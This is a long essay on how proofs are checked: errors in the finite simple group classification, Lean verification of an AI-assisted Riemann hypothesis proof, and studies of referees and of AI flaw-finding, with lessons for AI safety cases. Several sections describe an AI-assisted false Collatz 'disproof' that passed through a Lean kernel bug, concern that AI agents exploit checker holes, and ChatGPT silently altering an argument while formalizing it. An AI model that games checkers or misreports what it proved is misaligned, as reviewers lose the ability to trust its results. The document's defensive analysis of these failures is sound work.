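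Walter's proof used a particular family of simple groups. He assumed that when an involution acts on a group in this family, the simple groups that appear in the involution's centralizer also belong to the family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements.

The group's elements come from two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 members, each written a + bi, where a and b are remainders after division by 7 and i² = −1. Swapping i and −i gives an involution on the group, much like complex conjugation on the complex numbers. This involution fixes, among others, the elements whose matrices contain no i, which form PSL₂(7), a simple group with 168 elements. But 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of two.

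A specialist could do this calculation without difficulty, but the step stood for forty years, so either nobody had tried the example or nobody who tried it had told the rest of the field. The second-generation volumes offered a way around the problem, but borrowing from them would have meant formalizing many more results, so Axiom asked Lyons and Solomon instead. A theory Solomon had developed in 1976 suggested a new route, and the agents used it to prove a theorem called "Preservation of simple tops", which shows that, under the conditions the proof needs, the relevant simple group survives when one passes between certain subgroups. The theorem is part of a 35-page paper that completes the proof.

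The error did not look local at first. Group theorists had meant mistakes that could be fixed on the spot, and the first repair needed a new theorem and the advice of two people who had worked on the original proof. After the formalization, however, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter repair that uses only methods from the first-generation proof. The experts of the 1980s could probably have made this repair if someone had shown them the counterexample. Their confidence that they could repair the errors they found seems to have been justified, but they were overconfident about finding them.

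### The Tsinghua project

A team at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, which includes Testa, had started on the classification earlier in the year. Its system, FormaTheoria, works directly from books and papers. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system stops at any doubtful passage and refers the question to a person.

| | FormaTheoria | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
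| Result | Four theorems used in the classification | The whole classification |
| Time | 22 January to 2 August 2026 | 24 days in October 2026 |
| Lean code | 994,000 lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Literature | 15 works, 1,037 pages | 715 works |

The last of the four theorems, named after Bender and Suzuki, depends on 30,298 formal statements, and the longest chain of results, each using the one before it, has 458 links. The team said in September that it was still very far from finishing the whole classification. Eight weeks later Axiom had finished it, partly by reusing about 1.2 million lines from the Tsinghua project.

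The two projects therefore do not confirm each other independently. Lean checked the shared code again, so a faulty step could not have survived, but a definition the Tsinghua team misunderstood could have passed into Axiom's version unchanged. The odd-order theorem has stronger independent confirmation. Gonthier's version was written in a different proof assistant from Lean, and Yawara Ishida's *odd-order* (2026) is a separate Lean proof developed from textbooks.

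Even standard textbooks contained errors that careful readers had missed. The paper on *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a wrong condition in the definition of one type of subgroup. Both of the main books on the odd-order theorem contain this mistake, so comparing them would not have revealed it. A well-known textbook by Huppert had a divisor in the wrong place, and different sources used the name "Suzuki 2-group" for different things. Reviewers who each read only one source would struggle to find the naming conflict, because each source can be correct by its own definition.

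### Two proofs that needed a computer from the start

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later, so even an error in a short proof can go unnoticed for years. In their 1976 proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed by hand, over hundreds of pages, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that no such map could contain any of them. According to Remmert and Waldecker, this took 1,200 hours on three machines.

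The handwritten half of the proof caused more trouble than the computer's half, which was the one Tymoczko and other philosophers had worried about. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt found a mistake in the handwritten half, which Appel and Haken corrected. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, gave up and wrote their own, which used 633 arrangements and a computer check of both halves. Gonthier based his formal proof of 2005 on theirs. We therefore know from the machine check that the theorem is true, but we learn much less from it about whether mathematicians had good reason to accept the proof of 1976.

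Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. According to the conjecture, no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges, which fill about 74 percent of space. The proof consisted of some 300 pages and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not verify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

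Hales wanted more than 99 percent certainty. In 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, which he expected to take twenty years. He and about twenty collaborators finished in 2014. They found many small errors and a gap in the original text, repaired them all, and formalized a reorganized version of the proof. The referees had been right about the theorem, but their 99 percent was only an overall impression, since they couldn't calculate how likely an error was in the parts they hadn't checked.

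### A counterexample that did not settle the matter

Vladimir Voevodsky found the repairable one of his two errors himself, while lecturing on his own work in 1999 and 2000. The other was a false theorem he had announced with Mikhail Kapranov in 1989. Carlos Simpson published a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof was wrong, and Voevodsky continued to believe the proof until 2013. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss a property of good proofs that this one lacked. Kenny Easwaran calls a proof convertible if anyone with a counterexample to the theorem could trace it through the proof and find the step that fails. Without this property, even a correct objection may not change anyone's mind. According to 虎嗅网, the experience persuaded Voevodsky that people cannot reliably check complicated proofs, and he turned to proof assistants.

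### A check that the author asked for

In December 2020 Peter Scholze publicly asked for help with a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about liquid vector spaces, a new foundation for parts of analysis. He thought it might be his most important theorem. Study groups around the world were reading the surrounding theory, but as far as he knew, all had stopped before this proof. He still had some doubts himself, and he feared that a referee would follow the general outline and trust him on the details.

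Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who formalized the theorem in Lean. They verified the part that worried Scholze most by mid-2021 and finished the rest in July 2022, finding only small slips. Commelin also discovered that a much simpler construction could replace a difficult ingredient, and Scholze said the work had taught him what made the proof succeed. The volunteers had to understand the argument to formalize it, and their work helped explain the proof as well as check it. A check by AI agents might not have the same effect.

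### When experts cannot agree what a step says

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, r is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is much smaller than 128. The conjecture says that such cases are rare. For any fixed exponent larger than 1, c exceeds r raised to that exponent only finitely many times.

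Few people could follow the papers, which relied on a theory that Mochizuki had developed over many years. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing them with him in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 had a gap that no small change could close. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different copies of the same object as identical. A journal run by his institute published the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but did not handle the submission.

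Community review has not settled the dispute as of late 2026. Both sides have agreed since 2018 that it centres on Corollary 3.12, but they disagree on how to interpret the argument there, so length is not the main difficulty. Splitting the proof among more reviewers would not help, since each would first need to know what the disputed objects are. A formal proof would require someone to define those objects exactly, and Mochizuki has spoken in favour of using Lean. But if an attempt got stuck at Corollary 3.12, his supporters could still reply that the person writing the code had misunderstood the theory.

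### How well community checking worked

Division of labour failed in three ways. No one had completed the quasithin part, Walter's paper was complete but wrong, and the Suzuki 2-groups had two conflicting definitions. A second reviewer for each paper might have found Walter's mistake, but someone has to check the list of parts to find a missing one, and read two parts together to find conflicting definitions. Gorenstein did some of this work for the classification, but even he missed the quasithin gap. A proof assistant does it automatically, because it will not accept the final theorem until every part is present and consistent with the others.

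Group theorists were especially good at repairing errors, but this depended on conditions that many safety arguments will not have. They worked on their problem for decades, published nearly everything, and attacked it from several directions, so one person's mistake was often in an area that others knew well. A safety case for an AI model may have a handful of readers and a few weeks for review, and parts of it may be confidential. The absence of reported errors would then be very little evidence that the argument is correct.

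The theorems themselves did remarkably well:

| Theorem | Proof announced | Machine check finished | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem | 1963 | 2012 | 49 |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | 29 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1981 | 2026 | 45 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 |
| Liquid vector spaces | 2019 | 2022 | 3 |

All five were true, but even in a random sample, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. This sample wasn't random, because people spend years formalizing a theorem only if they already believe it. Only a true theorem can reach the third column, so Voevodsky and Kapranov's, which was false, could not have. Famous theorems also attract far more readers than ordinary ones, so their errors are more likely to be found. But historians and journalists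 are drawn to dramatic mistakes, so stories in which a proof goes wrong are probably overrepresented. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these biases, so the cases can show how checking fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

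## Inspections of machine-checked proofs: what a checker's acceptance establishes

The machine checks of those five theorems are only as trustworthy as the software that ran them and the people who told it what to check. In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out what to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

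1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another one with the same name?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Eight days later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines and no comments. No paper explained the argument, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it himself, so mathematicians urgently needed answers to Buzzard's questions. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a certificate of correctness, *Lean verification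 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through those questions one by one.

### The four questions applied to the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Its input s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib's definition comes to this. If

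- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is ½. The last condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib had to assign one.

A small detail can make a formal statement differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that looks right but uses natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile, but no valid proof of it exists.

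The definition of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adapted it to what they were able to prove. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it, and volunteers read the definitions again after the announcement. According to Maier, the proof combines with an existing formalization to give Robin's inequality, an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. Someone who doesn't trust Mathlib's zeta function can examine this statement about divisors instead.

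Compiling a large proof may require a computer that few mathematicians own. Anthropic had earlier formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked Buzzard to look at it. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic then lent him, so he was checking the company's proof on the company's computer.

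The Riemann proof had more independent checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files on the day of the release, according to his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026). Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University was next, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026). By the following day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file containing the proof without the programs that built it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports another full check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped write the proof. But Sutherland published his logs and Rubinstein published his scripts, so others can repeat their checks without Claude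 Code.

To answer the third question, the community wrote a file containing only the statements and importing only Mathlib. Two separate tools, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, compared these statements with what Alpöge's code proves and found that they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte for byte the same as the official one. He notes that the four other theorems in the release, which generalize the hypothesis, cover only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The term "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often covers more than that, and only someone who reads the statements would notice the difference.

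For the last question, people ran the proof through kernels that different programmers had written:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Part of Lean itself | Accepted all 175,187 files, one at a time |
| nanoda | A separate kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted the whole export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | A kernel written in Lean and modelled on the official one | Accepted every file |
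| con-leche | A kernel with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction | Accepted the whole export in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | A Rust version of con-leche | Accepted the whole export |

Five files exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. The certificate lists the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November this kernel was still checking the export as a whole. The official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not finished either. The communities therefore issued their certificate slightly early, though several complete checks already supported it.

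### How much of the length was necessary

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he expected the proof to be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Alpöge had also written that a prose version came to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted days later that this figure was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he wrote of the contents, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

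He was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein ran it through Lean's official kernel, a hardened variant of that kernel and the four others in the table. After five hours all six had accepted it. Some of the reduction in length probably comes from denser writing, since Sernau's more readable edition has 300,000 lines, but that edition is still less than a fiftieth of the original.

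The shorter proof is still not compact. Rubinstein's draft guide to it runs to 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it yet proves outright. Readers have made more progress with the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate about prime numbers, followed by two well-understood steps from the estimate to the hypothesis. Its contributors used Lean to check these two steps separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. A mathematician who wants to understand the proof therefore knows that the difficulty lies in the estimate.

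### When Lean has proved a different theorem

Few results have a short formal statement that experts vetted in advance. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who sees a paper with accepted Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the paper.

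The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is hard to check because it is so long. The file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 of those lines, which include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it.

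Proving a theorem helps to rule out definitions that make it too strong, but someone has to read the definitions to rule out those that make it too weak. Suppose the definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the agents could not have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and probably easier to prove. A definition that fitted every group would make the classification trivially true.

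Some mathematical claims are hard even to state formally. In 2026, contributors proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

### When Lean has checked a different argument

Suppose that the formal statement is right and the proof is valid. The written proof that comes with it may still be wrong, because the translation into Lean may have changed the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a false proof that

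x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1.

The inequality is true, but their proof factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned code that compiled. A user who checked only whether the code compiled would have concluded that their own proof was sound.

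They found similar changes in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean code, which is why the Lean version needs the additional derivative. The total is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's version looks right, but Lean did not check it. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a substantially different argument to prove a different bound, which is hard to compare with the one in the paper.

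Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and ask that the prose go through normal peer review. They don't claim that the written proof contains an error. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no computer can solve. Like the theorems on proof length, this result concerns the worst case, and it doesn't prevent anyone from translating an ordinary paper faithfully.

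*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system for Euclidean geometry that splits a written proof into segments and translates each one separately. If the written proof has a gap, a faithful translation fails there, whereas an ordinary proof search might find a way around the gap without reporting it. Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, applies a similar idea to statistics papers. AI agents follow a paper's own proofs step by step, and they try to prove a statement only after it has passed a comparison with the paper. If a result depends on something that Lean has not proved, the verdict names that assumption.

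Wang tested this on the original versions of three published papers that were later corrected. In each one, the agents found the known error at the step identified in the correction. When the same AI model worked on these papers with Lean but without the procedure, it classified fewer results correctly on the longest paper. It also reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower ones.

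The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it came without a written argument. A safety case probably could not avoid it, since the people deciding whether to deploy a model would read a prose document. If a proof assistant had accepted a formal version, they would know that the formal claim holds, but they could not rely on the explanations, intermediate claims or stated margins in the prose unless someone had compared it with the formal version.

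### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of it in Lean. Lean's kernel and a separate checker, nanoda, both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

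de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean lets users define new types of object in terms of existing ones. In one unusual form of definition, a part that seemed to play no role disappeared before the kernel had checked it, and an ill-formed expression hidden there could produce a contradiction. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, rejects the suggestion of closing that route. Someone who wants to cheat can also edit Lean's compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs wherever they come from.

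The other checker, nanoda, did examine the spot that the kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a different kind of expression, and the hidden expression happened to be of that kind. Nanoda's developer had fixed this bug about a week before the kernel bug was reported, but the proof had passed an earlier version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

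Two independent checkers protect much better against accidents than against attackers. Like two independent legs of a safety argument, they would rarely both fail by accident. But an attacker can search for a hole in each checker and a single proof that exploits both, and AI models have become good at finding holes. The Riemann proof contains code that skips some of the front end's checks, which is legitimate but leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Maier gives this as the reason for running several kernels on the proof.

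In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls that people had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless asked to, but he did see a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs people found in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants. He concluded that Lean needed a kernel that had been proved correct.

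### Kernels that come with a proof

Breitner began with a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, so that nobody had to trust the whole program. It worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a kernel in Lean, and a proof about it. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

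This guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Set theory itself is consistent.
- The official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche.
- The compiler and other software that turn con-leche into a running program work correctly.

The last of these assumptions is the reason for con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche. Breitner used AI to write the translation, and then a verification tool to prove that it follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug. In practice, a bug in the official kernel would matter here only if the proof about con-leche happened to depend on it, although the assumption about that kernel looks circular because con-leche is supposed to protect users from the kernel's mistakes. Claude helped to write the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche and the proof about it, which is a slight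 weakness. This doesn't apply to nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently.

Size may become a problem before bugs do. The largest Lean project de Moura mentions has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to that size.

### Are independent checkers worth the trouble?

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz affair. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects to storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then breaking down because of the extra weight and finding that the spare won't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and this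 time nanoda had failed as well.

Paulson would make the kernel smaller instead. Isabelle and related systems start from a few basic principles and derive more complicated kinds of definition from them. This is laborious, but the derivations lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in one cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has such definitions built in, and the bug was in that part. Paulson doesn't claim that his approach prevents all errors, and mentions that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

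In a postmortem published two days later, De Moura points out that it took two distinct bugs to get the false proof past both checkers. He also had new evidence from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. This comes close to the kind of case that Paulson had never seen, although these errors came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that anyone believed. Lean's developers seem to agree with Paulson in part about the kernel's size, since they have begun to simplify it and are working on smaller kernels.

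The Riemann proof gives some support to both of them. Its export takes up 62 gigabytes, the kind of bulk Paulson complains about. But the export is inert data, so people could check the proof without running any of the code Alpöge and Claude had written, and a program by someone unconnected with them accepted it in half an hour. Being able to check a proof this way probably justifies the large file when the proof comes from an AI system that might have an incentive to cheat.

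### What a person still has to read

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows how little of the code a reader needs in order to know what the proof establishes. Two short files contain the whole claim. One defines the generalized statements, and the other proves them and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. Other results require more reading:

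| Theorem | Length of the Lean proof | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | One short definition, and the Mathlib definitions it uses |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof yet | More than 10,000 lines, for the statement alone |

The amount of reading depends on how many of the necessary definitions experts have already vetted, and has little to do with the length of the proof. A reader also has to look at the list of axioms, which takes a moment, and confirm that the checkers were up to date, since an old version of nanoda accepted the false disproof. Anyone who wants to rely on a written version of the argument has to compare it with the code or referee it in the usual way.

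A formal claim that an AI model is safe would be near the bottom of this table. It would need definitions of the model, the situations it may meet and the outcomes that count as harm, and AI developers have no equivalent of Mathlib to take them from. Reviewers could test such definitions, much as Robin's inequality tests Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. They might ask for formal proofs that the definitions give the right answer in known cases, such as a proof that a model that reveals its users' passwords to anyone who asks counts as unsafe. A Lean proof that this model is safe would show that the definition of harm is wrong.

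## Experiments and surveys: how well people and models find errors

People or AI models have to find the errors in a safety case's definition of harm and in the parts that remain in prose, because a proof assistant cannot check whether the definition is right or whether the prose is sound. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from mathematics, where researchers have given experts short arguments to judge, recorded their eye movements and asked journal editors what referees check.

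### Do mathematicians agree about a short proof?

In 2003 Selden and Selden asked eight undergraduates whether four short arguments in number theory were valid proofs. Working without help, the students did no better than guessing. Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement", but they hadn't tested any. In 2008 Keith Weber gave the same arguments to eight mathematicians, who were unanimous about two of them, split seven to one on another, and split six to two on the remaining one.

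Four years later Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, added two more arguments and compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year students. Participants read alone, with no time limit, and judged each argument "valid" or "invalid". Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians reliably rejected these, but the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed widely about the other three, splitting six to six on one.

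The comments on that argument suggest why. One mathematician couldn't tell which definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm the author had started from, though she expected the argument to work. Another thought it was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Inglis and Alcock saw two possible explanations for the split. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others noticed, or they may all have understood the argument the same way but disagreed about how much an author may leave out.

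Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these explanations in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Participants who had accepted it then saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and they usually kept their view. If they had simply overlooked the problem, many should have changed their minds, so different standards probably explain much of the disagreement. Stubbornness could have the same effect, but those who accepted the argument were less confident than those who rejected it, which makes stubbornness a little less likely.

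Disagreement seems much rarer when the argument is of a familiar kind. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98 percent agreed about three of them, which used standard methods. Sixty-two percent accepted a computer-assisted argument as a proof, and 39 percent accepted a visual one. The participants considered these two arguments unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

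A safety case is more like the disputed arguments than the standard ones. It mixes test results, calculations and expert judgement, and AI developers have no long-established conventions about what an author may leave out. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same safety case without either making a mistake. They would need to agree on a standard before they started, because the mathematicians' experience suggests that showing one reviewer the other's objection often won't resolve the disagreement.

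### Where readers look

Eye-movement recordings showed that the mathematicians and the students both looked at the formulas for about six minutes in total, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between the formulas, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as an effort to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

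Neither group started by getting an overview. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time. This was odd, because 92 percent of mathematicians in a survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber had said they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Perhaps the proofs were too short to need skimming.

Inglis and Alcock repeated the test with real research papers in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018). Ten mathematicians each chose a paper they had been planning to read, between 4 and 53 pages long, and read it as if they had to summarize it for a database of reviews. They took between 17 and 65 minutes. Nobody skimmed, which the researchers defined as having one's attention reach the last third of the paper during the first third of the time. One participant didn't understand the introduction and never got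 much beyond the first few pages.

The ten were reading to understand, so a referee looking for mistakes may read differently. Inglis and Alcock also admit that mathematicians may use "skimming" for something much slower than the researchers had in mind. The whole hour might have been the skim, with line-by-line reading coming later or, for most papers, not at all. Either way, experts' descriptions of how they read are doubtful evidence of what they do, and almost everything known about refereeing comes from such descriptions.

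### What referees check

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some proofs checked. One of the six added that in practice he was happy to find a referee who checked only some. On average, the editors estimated that 52 percent of referees check correctness well. Editors of top journals put the share at 61 percent and editors of middling ones at 43 percent. The editors' estimates of how long the checking should take ranged from 5 to 80 hours.

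These figures are rough because there were so few replies, but a much larger interview study had similar results. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Interviewees said they usually spend eight to ten hours on a paper. Many said that instead of reading line by line, they look for the structure of the argument, find the few places where something difficult or new has to happen, and read those closely. They also check anything suspicious carefully, and are less careful with papers by authors with a good record. One referee wrote, "I did not check everything in detail", but was comfortable with the overall structure. An editor who receives a thin report may ask for another, but one admitted that he usually publishes the paper, grudgingly.

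This is a sensible way to use ten hours, but it can miss false steps that look routine. Greiffenhagen summarizes an earlier set of interviews with seven mathematicians, which found that referees compare a paper's results with what they already know and check in detail mainly those that seem surprising. Referees are therefore least likely to check a false step when it looks routine and they trust the author, and every step of an obfuscated argument looks routine.

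Referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they ask the author to explain a passage they cannot follow. The author can usually fill the gap, but occasionally tries, fails and withdraws the paper. So refereeing is useful partly because it makes authors explain themselves, which requires a referee willing to admit confusion and enough time for the author to reply. A safety review that ends with a list of comments a day before a model's release would lose most of this benefit.

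Mathematics journals normally use one referee per paper, because a second reading would cost so much work. Geist and colleagues therefore used conferences to study whether referees agree. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

| Venue | Agreement between two referees |
|---|---|
| One mathematics conference | 0.78 |
| Seven conferences in theoretical computer science | 0.20 to 0.56 |
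| Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences | 0.13 on average |

Mathematical referees may agree even if they have not both checked the proofs. They were grading whether to accept a paper, which also depends on how interesting it is, and two referees who both trusted a famous author would agree without checking anything. Löwe, one of the three researchers, concludes in another paper that peer-review data on agreement between raters cannot show whether mathematics is exceptional. For the same reason, several signatures on a safety review are weak evidence unless each reviewer states which parts they checked.

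### Whether AI models find the actual flaw

AI models can read every line of a long argument without getting tired or being influenced by who wrote it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they also find the errors, using five sets of questions with written solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had marked the errors in the flawed solutions, so the researchers could check separately whether a model rejected a flawed solution and whether it identified the real error.

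The most carefully made set has 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each comes with a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one. An AI model drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, rewrote most of the drafts so that the error would fool a non-expert even after a search of the internet. Five models had these results:

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions whose error it named | Correct solutions rejected |
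|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

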